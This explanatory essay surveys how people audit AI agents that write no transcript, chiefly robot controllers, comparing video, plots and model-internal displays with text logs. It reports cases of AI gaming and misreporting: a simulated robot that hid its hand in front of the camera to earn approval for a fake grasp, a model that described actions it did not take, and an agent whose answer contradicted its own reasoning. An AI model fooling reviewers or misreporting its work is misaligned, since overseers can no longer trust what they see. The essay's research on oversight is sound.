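# How people audit AI agents that leave no readable transcript

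## What a human auditor has to judge when there is no transcript

Auditing an AI agent means judging whether something the agent did was acceptable and working out why it happened. An agent is any system that repeatedly takes in observations and chooses actions, such as a chatbot with access to a web browser, a program that plays Ms. Pac-Man, or the controller of a robot arm. Agents built on language models usually write text as they work, which an auditor can read, but game-playing agents and most robot controllers write nothing. To find out what those agents did, an auditor has to use video, plots of recorded numbers, or pictures that researchers compute from the network's internals.

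Suppose a two-armed robot is putting a peg into a socket. Its own success check, which uses only data from the joints, records a success, but a second automatic check flags the run as suspicious for a human to review. Bedi (2026) simulated the first part of this situation in *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* Bedi kept 500 peg insertions that had passed the robot's own check and compared each with the simulator's record of where the peg was. In 159 of them, the peg was not in place.

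Bedi's robot followed a fixed script. If a learned controller that predicts ahead had moved the arms instead, the auditor's file would contain no sentences, only camera frames, joint positions, the actions sent to the motors and, for every time step, a long vector of numbers from inside the network.

### What the record holds

An episode is one run of an agent from start to finish, and a flagged episode is one that an automatic check has marked for human review. The verdict is the auditor's decision on a flagged episode, including the reason. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that maps what the agent observes to what it does. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and states. In *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, Oh (2026) writes it as (s₀, a₀, r₀, s₁, a₁, r₁, …, s_T), where s is the state of the environment, a is an action and r is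 the reward, the score that training tries to raise.

Some agents also have a world model, a learned model that predicts what will follow from an action. In Oh's scheme it has four parts:

- An encoder compresses the current observation x_t into a vector z_t, the latent state.
- A recurrent update keeps a running summary of the past, h_t = H(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}).
- A dynamics model predicts the latent state z_t from h_t alone, without any new observation.
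- A decoder turns h_t and z_t back into an image.

To look ahead, the system encodes the present once. The policy then picks an action, the update and the dynamics model produce the next latent state, and this repeats for a set number of steps. The chain of predicted latent states is an imagined rollout. (Oh uses "rollout" only for imagined sequences, but many robotics papers also use it for real runs.) The dynamics model draws its predictions from a probability distribution, so one starting point can lead to several futures. If latent states only have to support planning, designers can leave out the decoder, in which case there is no picture for anyone to look at.

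In *Rollout then Recycle*, Selvaraj, Uttini and Kuosmanen (2026) released 3,718 real episodes from cheap tabletop robot arms, about 26 hours in all. Three cameras filmed each episode at 20 frames per second, while the system logged joint and gripper positions and actions, six numbers at a time for one arm and twelve for two. An episode averages roughly 25 seconds and 1,500 images. The files follow a widely used format described in *LeRobot* (Cadene, Aliberts and colleagues, 2026). The text in this format describes the task the robot was given and doesn't explain why the robot moved as it did.

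A language-model agent, by contrast, leaves a log that can include the instructions it received, its replies, its chain of reasoning, its calls to tools such as a code interpreter, what the tools returned, and metadata such as timestamps and error codes (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, 2026). An auditor of robots would probably miss the reasoning most. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that intent often appears there before any outward action reflects it. Reading also takes time, and Dubois and colleagues call it impractical to read every transcript in a large set, but the auditor at least knows the language the transcripts are written in.

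Stated reasons can still mislead. In *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026) had the general-purpose model GPT-6-Astra steer a simulated robot arm and write a short description at each step. It failed in 63 of 800 episodes. In 25 of those, it declared the task complete too early. In 12 others, the task was to stop a sliding cube on a given pass over a target. The model described its last move as positioning the gripper near a button, but the fingertips pressed the button. The text in these episodes also named the pass the model was waiting for. The researchers did not check those statements against the cube's actual position, and they claim only that the text shows what the model intended to do. The peg robot's auditor has much less to work with, because there is no stated intention to compare with the footage.

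### Three questions that need different evidence

The auditor of the peg episode may want to know what happened, what caused the agent's choice, or what the agent is generally trying to do. People easily confuse these questions, and a display that helps answer one can be useless for another.

An auditor has to judge what physically happened. In one case from *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), a robot fails to grasp a black bowl and then moves its empty gripper along the usual path to the plate, as if it held the bowl. A camera with a clear view is enough to catch this failure, but joint data may not be. Bedi trained one automatic detector on joint velocities and another on the final camera image to find failures among apparent successes. On peg insertion, the joint detector caught 65% and the camera detector 94%. When the task was to pass a cube from one arm to the other, they caught 97% and 99%, because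 a failed transfer changes the load on the arm. Bedi considers the joint figures optimistic, since they depend on velocity differences of about one part in a thousand, which a real sensor's noise would hide.

An auditor may also find that the robot did nothing wrong. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) reviews every failed episode of two model-driven robot policies on the RoboLab-120 benchmark, comparing the final scene with the result from the benchmark's programmed verifier. The benchmark was at fault in 121 of 173 failures for one policy and 135 of 206 for the other, about two-thirds overall. The review covered only failures, so it doesn't count episodes that the verifier wrongly marked as successes.

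The cause of the choice is harder to judge, because the same footage fits several causes. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a task in which a robot must pull a book from a shelf, vertically if another book lies on top of it and horizontally if not. Both motions were equally common in the human demonstrations that the policy learned from, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. In tests against a white background, which had mostly appeared with horizontal pulls, the policy succeeded 44% of the time. Often it pulled horizontally and the upper book fell. A viewer can see this happen but can't tell from the video whether the policy failed to detect the upper book or chose the motion based on the background.

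The researchers looked for the cause in the training data, using the method from *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), which estimates how much each demonstration raised or lowered the policy's success. It picked out horizontal pulls against a white background. After they rebalanced the data, success rose to 84%. That is decent evidence for the background explanation, but getting it required retraining the policy, which an auditor with one flagged episode and a few minutes can't do.

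A claim about an agent's general goal is a claim about how it would act in situations that have not come up yet. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a game-playing agent that was supposed to learn to collect a coin but learned to go to the end of the level. As long as the coin is at the end, the agent appears to be pursuing the intended goal in every episode. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if, for every distribution of situations in it, both goals have the same set of optimal policies. If an agent acts optimally, no amount of footage from such an environment will show which of the two goals it has.

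*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) shows how much testing it can take to work out what an agent prefers. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object of one colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross, then put each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They ran 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs of objects, so a single flagged episode would have been one of 27,600 observations of that agent. From these choices they fitted a score for each object, and the scores predicted which of two objects an agent would pick more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. Overall, shape mattered more than colour.

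Researchers can test whether a display helps people with such questions. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) propose asking people to predict an agent's next action, pick its goal from a list, or find a change in the scene that would have altered its choice. Researchers can check the answers to all three, unlike people's own ratings of how well they understood, which Gyevnar and Towers consider insufficient by themselves. They also suggest recording how long people take, although they call that measure very noisy.

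### Five displays

A display is whatever the auditor looks at to reach a verdict. Without a transcript there are five main kinds.

- Video replay takes the stored camera frames or game screens and plays them back, so that the auditor sees the episode much as a bystander would have.
- A state visualization takes recorded quantities, such as positions, speeds, detected objects or the network's estimates of future reward, and the auditor sees them as curves or as a map.
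- A saliency map takes an input image and the policy network, and the auditor sees a heat map over the image marking the parts said to have influenced the choice.
- A decoded imagined rollout takes the latent states that a world model predicted for a series of actions, and the auditor sees them as a short film of the predicted future.
- A counterfactual re-simulation takes a chosen moment of the episode and one change, such as a different background, and the auditor sees how the agent carries on from there.

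Video and state visualizations mostly show what happened. Auditors use saliency maps and re-simulations to try to find what caused a choice. For the bookshelf robot, the obvious re-simulation would keep the same shelf and change the background. That requires restoring the starting state, but Selvaraj and colleagues did not record where the objects stood at the start of their episodes. A decoded rollout shows what the world model predicted, which explains a choice only if the agent used the prediction. None of the five directly shows an agent's general aim, so an auditor has to infer it from many episodes, preferably unusual ones.

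### Where a verdict goes wrong

Error can enter at two places. The display may misrepresent the agent, or the reader may misread a display that is perfectly accurate.

Display fidelity is how accurately a display shows what happened or what drove the agent's choice. *xSRL* (2024) measures it for a graph that summarises an agent's behaviour, by counting how often the graph predicts the action the agent took. The best score was 63.4%, which fell to 42.8% when an adversary interfered with the agent. Even at the best score, a person who read the graph perfectly would be wrong about more than a third of the actions. For displays that mark certain inputs as important, the usual test, according to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is to remove those inputs and see whether the agent's performance collapses, then remove the other inputs instead and see whether it holds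 up.

Plain video has problems too. In Selvaraj and colleagues' recordings, one front camera was misaligned for most of the policies. The researchers also cut successful episodes as soon as the task was complete but let failures run until the operator stopped them, so a clip's length reveals whether the episode succeeded. They warn people who train models on the data about this, but a human reviewer could also pick up the cue without noticing.

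Misreading is easiest to see where the display is exact. *SPECOLA* (Mensah and Kress-Gazit, 2026) presents a tool that replays a simulated robot's video beside a running score for each rule the robot should obey. An engineer writes the rule in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for statements about signals over time. If a wrist motor's torque command u must stay within 12 newton-metres, the score is 12 − |u|, so a command of 9 gives +3 and a command of 14 gives −2. For a rule that must hold throughout a time window, the score is the lowest value in the window. The arithmetic introduces no fidelity gap. The sign shows whether the robot kept the rule, and the size shows by how much, which a bare "success" would leave out.

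But somebody has to understand the rule. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave 62 people rules in this notation and asked whether every plan that obeyed them would win a simple game of capture the flag. Average accuracy was 45%. Half of the rules in the test pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. People tended to answer "valid" and did especially badly on rules that allowed a loss. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat. Rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no detectable difference, and people were almost as confident when wrong as when right. The participants judged rules in advance, without a score curve, so the 45% does not tell us how accurately people would read a tool like SPECOLA. The study is still evidence against assuming that people will understand a display because it is precise.

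The remedy depends on whether the error is in the evidence or in the auditor's interpretation of it. Training auditors won't correct a saliency map that marks the wrong pixels. It may help when an auditor looks at the right frame but draws the wrong conclusion, which a better camera would not fix.

### Minutes and error rates

The review budget is the total human time available for judging flagged episodes. The idea of limiting the number of human audits comes from research on overseeing AI systems that are not fully trusted. Watching the 26 hours of footage from Selvaraj and colleagues once, at normal speed and from one camera, would take more than three eight-hour days, without pausing to think about any episode.

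Three rates describe how good the verdicts are. The hit rate is the share of bad episodes that the auditor judges bad. The false-alarm rate is the share of good episodes that the auditor judges bad. The base rate is the share of reviewed episodes that are bad, and it does not depend on who reviews them.

Bedi's detectors are programs, not human auditors, but their results show how the hit rate, false-alarm rate and base rate together determine how many flagged episodes are actually bad. On peg insertion, the joint detector had a hit rate of 65% and a false-alarm rate of about 19%, compared with 94% and 1% for the camera detector. The base rate of bad episodes was 32%, which is high because Bedi shifted the objects and varied their friction to provoke failures. In 1,000 episodes at that rate, the joint detector would correctly flag about 205 and wrongly flag about 127. If only 1% of the episodes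 were bad, it would flag six or seven of the ten bad ones and about 184 good ones.

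## The comparison case: people reading text logs of language-model agents

An auditor can read a language-model agent's log, but reading it takes a while. In the two studies below that report times, a person needed 8 to 40 minutes per episode. In one of them, checking the labels brought the total to about two hours.

### Minutes per episode

In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) had four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging mark every error they could find in 148 logs. Most logs came from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require web searches and other tools. The rest came from SWE-bench, where the agent has to fix a bug in a software repository. The annotators checked each span, meaning a single call to the model or to a tool. For each error, they recorded the span, the type of error, the passage that showed it, a description, and whether the impact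 was low, medium or high. They also scored each episode as a whole from 1 to 5 on reliability, security, planning and how well the agent followed its instructions. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.7 per log.

Annotators took an average of 30 minutes to label a GAIA log and 40 to label a SWE-bench log. Machine-learning researchers then checked the labels in four rounds of about 20 minutes each, bringing the total to roughly 110 minutes per GAIA log and 120 per SWE-bench log. Everyone worked only from the log, so if an agent reported the contents of a web page, the annotators did not open the page to check. Deshpande and colleagues note that doing so would take more time.

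On a separate set of 63 logs, reviewers changed the labels of 5.3% of GAIA spans and 5.6% of SWE-bench spans. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign of high agreement between annotators. It is weaker evidence than it may appear, because the reviewers seem to have corrected existing labels instead of labeling the logs from scratch. In addition, about 71% of the spans in the main collection contain no error, and a reviewer who adds no label to an unlabeled span counts as agreeing.

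Badave, Borse and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, report much shorter times, about 8 to 12 minutes per log. Their agents worked on simulated industrial maintenance, for example looking for anomalies in the water flow of a chiller. (The reported total of 37 to 50 person-hours for 225 logs comes to 10 to 13 minutes each, so 8 minutes may be optimistic.)

The main reason for the difference is probably the length of the logs. The example log that Badave and colleagues print has four steps, each with a sentence of reasoning, one tool call and a brief result. In *TRAIL*, the average log has about 287,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for GAIA and about 617,000 for SWE-bench.

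The industrial reviewers also had a narrower job. They looked only for hallucinations, meaning claims or actions that the evidence, the task or the agent's assigned role did not support. They had to give the type and location of each hallucination, but they could ignore inefficiency and did not score the episode. Each log had one reviewer.

The reviewers may also have had some help. Badave and colleagues describe the review as blind, but the file for each log included a model's evaluation, with the type and location of the suspected hallucination. Reviewers were instructed to ignore the evaluation at first, but anyone who glanced at it would have known where to look.

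An auditor with a flagged episode needs a verdict and a reason, not a list of every error, and so probably needs less than 30 to 40 minutes for a log as long as those in *TRAIL*. But 8 to 12 minutes is realistic only for short logs and a single question.

### Logs too long to read in full

*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,243 failed episodes of search agents, which answer difficult questions by running web searches and opening pages. The average episode had 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens, or about 49,000 English words at three-quarters of a word per token. Adults typically read English non-fiction at around 240 words a minute. At that speed, the average log would take over three hours to read, the median log (39,400 tokens) about two hours, and each of the longest tenth about eight hours or more. These are rough estimates, since some of the questions were in Chinese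 and web pages don't read like ordinary prose.

By the same arithmetic, the average GAIA log in *TRAIL* would take about 15 hours to read, yet the annotators finished in half an hour. A few very large logs raise the average, and the raw files contain many identifiers and timestamps that nobody needs to read, but the annotators must still have skimmed a great deal.

Liang and colleagues thought reading every log in full without guidance would be too slow, so they first gave each log to the language model Claude Opus 4.6, along with the question, the agent's answer and the correct answer. The model proposed a few passages where the episode might have gone wrong, with a short reason for each. An annotator then checked the proposals against the log and could move the error to an earlier step, change its label or reject the proposal.

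This saves time, and annotators can reject a bad suggestion fairly easily, but it makes them more likely to miss errors in passages that the model didn't pick out. Only one person labelled each log, so there is no second set of labels to help estimate how often this happened.

Badave and colleagues' data give some idea of what a model would miss. If the human verdicts are correct, their model judge flagged 141 of 153 bad episodes (92%) and 36 of 71 good ones (51%). Used as a filter, it would pass nearly all the bad episodes on to a person, along with about half of the good ones. It was much worse at naming errors that show up only when the reader compares steps. The human reviewer found 17 logs in which the agent referred to something that had not occurred earlier in the episode, and the model reported that type of error in only three of them.

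Finding the step where an episode went wrong is harder still. Liang and colleagues' best automatic auditor, which used the model GPT-5.5, chose a step within the range that the annotators accepted in 59% of cases. It got both the step and the cause right in 38%. It took about three and a half minutes per episode, so it is far faster than a person reading everything, but an auditor who looked only where it pointed would often be looking in the wrong place. (Newer models may do better.)

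Reading only the end of the log is not a good shortcut either. In Liang and colleagues' collection, only 46% of the decisive errors fell in the final third. The agents made another 17 tool calls, on average, after the decisive error.

### How often two readers agree

Having a second person read the same logs gives some idea of how reliable the first reader is. In *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), two people separately labelled 42 failed episodes of agents working on reasoning tasks. For each episode, they decided whether each of 17 kinds of error was present, such as repeating an action without making progress or skipping a necessary check. They agreed on 86.8% of the 714 yes-or-no decisions.

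This sounds high, but most of the answers were "no", and two people who mostly say "no" will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected if each person kept their own shares of "yes" and "no" answers but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 when two people always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

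If two people each say "yes" to a random 15% of the decisions, they will both say "yes" 0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25% of the time and both say "no" 0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25% of the time. They would agree on about 75% of the decisions without reading anything. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply a chance level of almost exactly 75%. Kappa is the improvement over chance as a fraction of the largest possible improvement, so here it is (0.868 − 0.75) / (1 − 0.75), or about 0.47.

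In another exercise in the same work, three people assigned each of 60 steps to one of six functions, such as planning or verification. Pairs of them agreed on only 63.2% of the steps on average, but kappa was again 0.47, because agreeing by luck is harder when people regularly use several labels. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) report kappa in *Annotrace*, a tool for labelling agent logs step by step, because raw agreement looks too good when one label is much more common than the others.

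Calculating from Zhou and colleagues' published figures gives about 57 decisions in which both readers marked an error and about 94 in which only one did. When one reader marked an error, the other also did so only slightly more than half the time.

If each decision has one right answer, one of the readers was wrong in each of those 94 cases. The average reader's error rate is therefore at least 6.6%, and it could be much higher, because both readers can make the same mistake. This bound is hard to improve with the studies discussed here, because they use the human labels as the reference and have nothing independent to check those labels against.

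When two people disagree about the same log, the disagreement must come from the readers or from labels with unclear boundaries. They should find it easier to agree on whether a log is acceptable than on the kind of error. Badave and colleagues' comparison of a person with a model suggests this too, since both found a hallucination in 141 logs but gave exactly the same types in only 82. Their kappa of 0.456, which they call inter-annotator agreement, also compares a person with a model, so it doesn't measure how often two human reviewers would have agreed.

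A model's labels can match a person's about as closely as two people's labels match each other. In the 42 failed episodes, labels from GPT-5.6-sol matched those of the two readers 88.0% of the time on average, with a kappa of 0.54.

Zhou and colleagues also showed annotators the model's label on another 60 steps. The annotators agreed with it 67.2% of the time, compared with 76.0% on the steps where it was hidden. The steps were different, so the comparison is imperfect, but there is no sign that people simply accepted the model's labels.

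### What a reader can do with text

Text logs are slow to read in full, but an auditor can often search them instead. In a quarter of Liang and colleagues' failed episodes, the correct answer appeared word for word in material the agent had already retrieved. Anyone with the correct answers can check this across all 1,243 logs with an ordinary text search. By contrast, an auditor has to watch the footage or build a detector to find out whether a robot's camera ever had a clear view of the peg.

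An auditor can also skip parts of a log. On average, the search agents' own reasoning made up 15,300 of the 65,100 tokens, and most of the rest was material returned by tools. The auditor could read just the reasoning in about 48 minutes and turn to the retrieved pages when something looked odd.

Reviewers of a text log can quote the passage behind a verdict, which makes the verdict easy for someone else to check. The annotators for *TRAIL* had to record the passage that showed each error, so a second person could go straight to it. A reviewer of a video can give a timestamp, but the next viewer still has to interpret the picture. In Badave and colleagues' chiller example, the anomaly-detection tool returned nothing, and the agent writing the summary then reported anomalies. The empty result appears directly above the claim in the log, so a second reader has little to interpret.

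The biggest advantage of text logs is that the agent often writes down its reasons. One question in Liang and colleagues' collection asks for the smallest cube that is the sum of two different positive cubes in two different ways. None exists, because a cube can never be the sum of two positive cubes. The agent answered 1729, which is a sum of two cubes in two ways but is not a cube.

The log shows that the agent worked out near the start that 1729 was not a cube and ruled it out for that reason. An auditor who saw only the answer might think the agent had mistaken 1729 for a cube. The annotators classed the failure as neglect of a condition in the question, not as an arithmetic mistake. The video of the bookshelf robot described earlier left two explanations open, and the viewer had no text to help choose between them.

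### When the reasons are missing or wrong

Liang and colleagues used only models that expose their reasoning, because they considered visible reasoning necessary for auditing in this much detail. They left agents with hidden reasoning for future work. An auditor of such an agent has a list of tool calls and results, which can be searched but, like robot footage, doesn't show why the agent made a choice.

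Even with the agent's reasoning visible, some logs were not enough to identify why it failed. Liang and colleagues started with 1,674 failed episodes and discarded 431 of them, about a quarter. They discarded some because the agent's answer turned out to be acceptable or the question was flawed, and others because part of the log was missing, the log never contained the decisive evidence, or the annotators could not single out one error as the cause.

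An agent can also contradict its own stated reasoning. Huang and colleagues describe an episode in which one agent split a question into parts and passed them to two others. One of the two had to check whether a certain man was an actor. It concluded in its reasoning that he was a software engineer, then answered "yes". The final answer to the whole question was correct, so someone checking only the outcome would have missed both the contradiction and eight rounds of searching that contributed nothing.

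A reader can catch that contradiction because both halves of it are in the log. It is much harder to notice reasoning that sounds plausible but leaves out what drove the choice. Under *AlphaDiana*'s rules for labelling errors, annotators should label only behaviour that the record supports, without guessing at a hidden cause, and shouldn't treat missing evidence as proof that something did not happen. An auditor following those rules can write that the agent ruled out 1729 and later submitted it, but not why it changed course unless the log contains a reason.

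A log therefore has high display fidelity for what the agent wrote and which tools it called, but it is uncertain how accurately it shows what caused a choice. Jedlicki and colleagues could compare their model's descriptions with the robot arm's motion, but they had no similar way to check whether a stated reason had produced a move.

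## Video replay of robot episodes

An auditor can't search a video for a word, and the video doesn't record the robot's reasons for its actions. But most robot recordings are short. Selvaraj and colleagues released tabletop episodes that average about 25 seconds, so an auditor could watch one from all three cameras in about 75 seconds. By comparison, people spent 8 to 40 minutes on a text log.

### Checking recordings by the thousand

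Companies that collect robot training data have to judge a lot of video. *From Video Review to Measurement* (Choghari, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) describes how Scale does it. Scale sells services of this kind, so it has an interest in presenting its methods well, and the article doesn't report how long reviewers spend on a clip or how often they are wrong. The recordings are training demonstrations rather than episodes of a finished policy, but the reviewers look for problems that an auditor would also care about, such as a task that stopped early, an object that fell out of reach or a camera that failed.

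Of 4,088 labelled demonstrations, 292 (7.1%) had failed the quality check. A program that passed every clip would be right 92.9% of the time and catch no bad ones. Choghari and colleagues therefore separately measured how many bad clips a program caught and how many good ones it passed.

They first gave a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) the full rulebook, some examples and a recorded clip, and asked whether the clip should pass. When the model saw the whole clip, it caught more bad clips but rejected too many good ones. When it saw only a few sampled frames, it passed more good clips but missed most of the bad ones. Having the same model check its answers made its judgments more conservative but no more useful.

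Choghari and colleagues blame the breadth of the question, which could explain both failures. A whole video contains many pauses, blurred frames and awkward grips, and a model given a long rulebook can find a reason to object to any of them. A handful of frames has fewer distractions but can easily miss the moment when something went wrong. In many of the rejected clips, for example, the picture looked fine until the last frame or last few frames turned green.

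The team then replaced the broad question with several narrow ones: whether the camera had failed, whether the robot had finished, whether an object had left the workspace for good, and whether two actions overlapped. For each question, a program arranged frames from across the clip in a labelled grid, always including the final ones. The model no longer had to assess the whole clip, and a reviewer could check its answer against the same frames.

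This method worked best for green frames, pixelation and colour corruption. A simpler script that looked only for visual artifacts caught slightly more of the bad clips but raised more false alarms. Both methods got worse when the team also used them to look for blur and smudges, because blur looks much like ordinary motion or poor lighting. Choghari and colleagues don't recommend letting any of the checks reject a clip unless a person confirms it.

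*RoboGaze* (2026) supports the case for narrow checks, although its 914 clips were generated rather than filmed. With standard prompting, models were right about only 17% of failure-free clips on average, reporting failures in the rest. *RoboGaze* splits a clip by subtask, has checkers look for particular kinds of failure in each part, and has a critic re-examine every failure they report. Accuracy on failure-free clips rose to 85%. Scale's second pass may have helped less because it reviewed a broad verdict, while the critic in *RoboGaze* reviews a specific claim about a few seconds of video.

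### What a program can approve without a person

Scale also had 9,145 labelled first-person clips of people carrying out tasks. On these clips, the best model used 120 simple measurements, mostly of blur, duration, motion and hand position. Given a random bad clip and a random good one, it would rank the bad one as worse about 80% of the time. Adding a vision-language model's answers made almost no difference.

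A ranking like this lets a company approve the clips that look safest and send only the rest to reviewers. Choghari and colleagues use "coverage" to mean the share of clips approved without review. At 50% coverage, the model missed 4% of the clips with badly positioned hands. Of the clips in which the person leaned on something for support, it missed 17% at 50% coverage and 52% at 70% coverage.

Approving clips at random would miss about 50% of the faulty ones at the lower setting and 70% at the higher, so at the higher setting the model was only modestly better than chance at spotting people who leaned on things. Suppose 20 of 1,000 clips have this fault. If the model approved half of all clips, reviewers would watch the other 500, and the model would wrongly approve three or four faulty clips. If it approved 70%, reviewers would watch 300, and it would wrongly approve about ten.

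The hardest clips to catch are those where every movement looks normal but the task makes no sense. In Scale's example, someone sprays a knife instead of sharpening it. The motion, lighting and duration are ordinary, so no simple measurement is out of range. Choghari and colleagues argue that a reviewer has to watch and understand the entire video to catch this. Someone who knew the instruction might spot the error from a single frame of the spray bottle, but they wouldn't know in advance which frame to check. In other clips, each step could look right and only the order be wrong.

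A robot can fail a task while moving normally. In *LIBERO-RECOVER*, one robot followed the usual path to the plate but carried nothing, so a check for jerky motion would have missed the failure. Failures like this limit how much time an auditor can save by watching only selected clips.

### What the camera can't see

An early example of video misleading its reviewers comes from research on training agents with human judgements. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of clips of an agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. The agent learned to behave in ways that a model of those answers predicted people would prefer. People took three to five seconds on average to answer, so the 700 comparisons used for one set of simulated robot tasks would take 35 to 58 minutes.

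OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was meant to learn to grasp an object. Instead, it placed its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it. The reviewers thought it had grasped the object and approved. A single flat image gave them too little information about depth, so looking more carefully would probably not have helped. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that people could judge distance.

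Christiano and colleagues allowed for human mistakes by assuming that people answered at random 10% of the time. But random mistakes partly cancel out over many comparisons, whereas a bad camera angle misleads everyone in the same direction. Training on human approval also rewards a policy for whatever looks right from that angle. A policy trained in another way isn't rewarded for this, though its gripper can still block the camera's view by accident.

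Limited camera views still cause errors nearly a decade after that experiment. In *PROVE*, Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built an automatic evaluator for simulated kitchen robots and tested it on 6,500 episodes that people had labelled. It uses 18 images from the end of each episode, six from each of three cameras. In a single view, a gripper near a correctly placed object can hide the gap between them, so the robot seems not to have let go. This makes a success look like a failure, the reverse of the 2017 case. The evaluator agreed with the human labels on 96.8% of episodes, but that figure is for the whole method and doesn't show how much the extra cameras helped.

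The end of a recording isn't always enough to judge an episode, however many cameras there are. In one of Lyu and colleagues' episodes, the robot had to lower the heat under a kettle. It turned the knob up instead, but the knob ended within the low range, so the simulator's check recorded a success. A reviewer would have to compare the knob's position before and after to notice the mistake. Across all the episodes, the simulator's checks matched people's judgments only 69% of the time.

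Such mistakes can also spread beyond a single audit. According to *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of ways to verify robot policies, human verdicts become training data for cheaper automatic checkers. A checker trained on verdicts from a misleading camera would probably learn the same mistake.

### Slow motion and judged intent

Auditors will often want to slow a recording down, because contact between a gripper and an object can last only a few frames. But slow motion can change what viewers think the actor intended. Converse, Caruso and Burns (2016), in *Slow Motion Increased Perceived Intent*, ran four experiments with 1,610 people, using surveillance footage of a murder and replays of violent contact in American football. People who saw the slow version tended to judge the action as more intentional, partly because they felt the person in the video had more time to act.

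The researchers used answers about a filmed shooting to simulate 1,000 juries of 12 people. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* (2016), 39 juries would have begun deliberations unanimously in favour of conviction after watching at normal speed, compared with 150 after slow motion. Telling viewers how much time had really passed reduced the effect but did not remove it. Showing them both speeds had the same result in four further experiments with 2,737 people, according to MindBlog's *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (2016).

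Studies of football referees are less consistent. In *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* (Spitz, Moors and colleagues, 2018), 88 elite referees judged 60 tackles, half at normal speed and half at quarter speed, and gave harsher penalties in slow motion. In *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced by video* (Mather and Breivik, 2020), 80 elite English officials judged whether the contact in each of 60 incidents was deliberate. They said yes 53.8% of the time in slow motion and 56.3% at normal speed, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Slow motion made them more severe about red-card offences and more lenient about yellow-card ones.

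Spitz and colleagues showed the same stretch of play at both speeds. Mather and Breivik kept every clip to six seconds, so their normal-speed clips included more of the build-up, which may matter when comparing the two studies. They also point out that the original sports experiment used a single clip and non-expert participants.

All of these viewers were judging people, and the evidence from experts is mixed, so it's unclear how strong the effect would be for robots. But at quarter speed, a 0.3-second pause lasts 1.2 seconds and could look like the robot is thinking something over. Football's rule-making body advises officials to use slow motion for facts such as the point of contact and normal speed for the intensity of an offence. An auditor could likewise use slow motion to see when the fingers touched the peg and normal speed to judge whether the robot hesitated.

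Camera position may also affect judgements of intent. *Body camera footage leads to lower judgments of intent than dash camera footage* reports that people saw less intent in footage from a camera on the actor's body than in footage from a car's dashboard. Many robots carry a camera on the wrist, and its footage might have a similar effect, so an auditor asking why a robot did something should probably also watch footage from an outside camera.

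### Watching for rare failures

People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises the original experiment, by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the displays did.

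Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, analysed five experiments with dashboard-camera clips. Drivers watched each clip for a third of a second and said whether it showed a hazard that needed an immediate response. In most of the experiments, 16 drivers completed two sessions, one with hazards in half of the clips and one with hazards in 4%.

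When the drivers learned after every clip whether they had been right, they missed more hazards in the session where hazards were rare. The difference was 32 percentage points for the least dangerous quarter of hazards and 12 points for the most dangerous. Without feedback, there was still an effect overall, but it was smaller, and the differences for those two groups were 9 and 6 points, neither clearly distinguishable from chance. In one experiment the researchers warned half of the drivers about the effect beforehand, but the warning didn't help.

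It matters whether people fail to see rare targets or see them and hesitate to report them. Researchers separate the two with measures of sensitivity, d′, and of the decision threshold, c:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A higher d′ means the person is better at telling bad cases from good ones. A higher c means the person needs more evidence before calling something bad.

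*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed substantially more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not reliably change. For example, if a reviewer flags 93% of bad episodes and 10% of good ones, and the first figure drops to 70% while d′ stays the same, the second drops to about 1%. The reviewer can still tell good episodes from bad ones as well as before but passes more of the doubtful ones, and sharper video wouldn't correct that.

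How much this affects an audit depends on which check flags the episodes. If 1% of all episodes are bad, only about 3% of those flagged by Bedi's joint detector would be bad, compared with about half of those flagged by the camera detector. These rates are very close to those in the two conditions of the driving experiments. A reviewer checking the joint detector's flags would be more likely to miss real failures than one checking the camera detector's.

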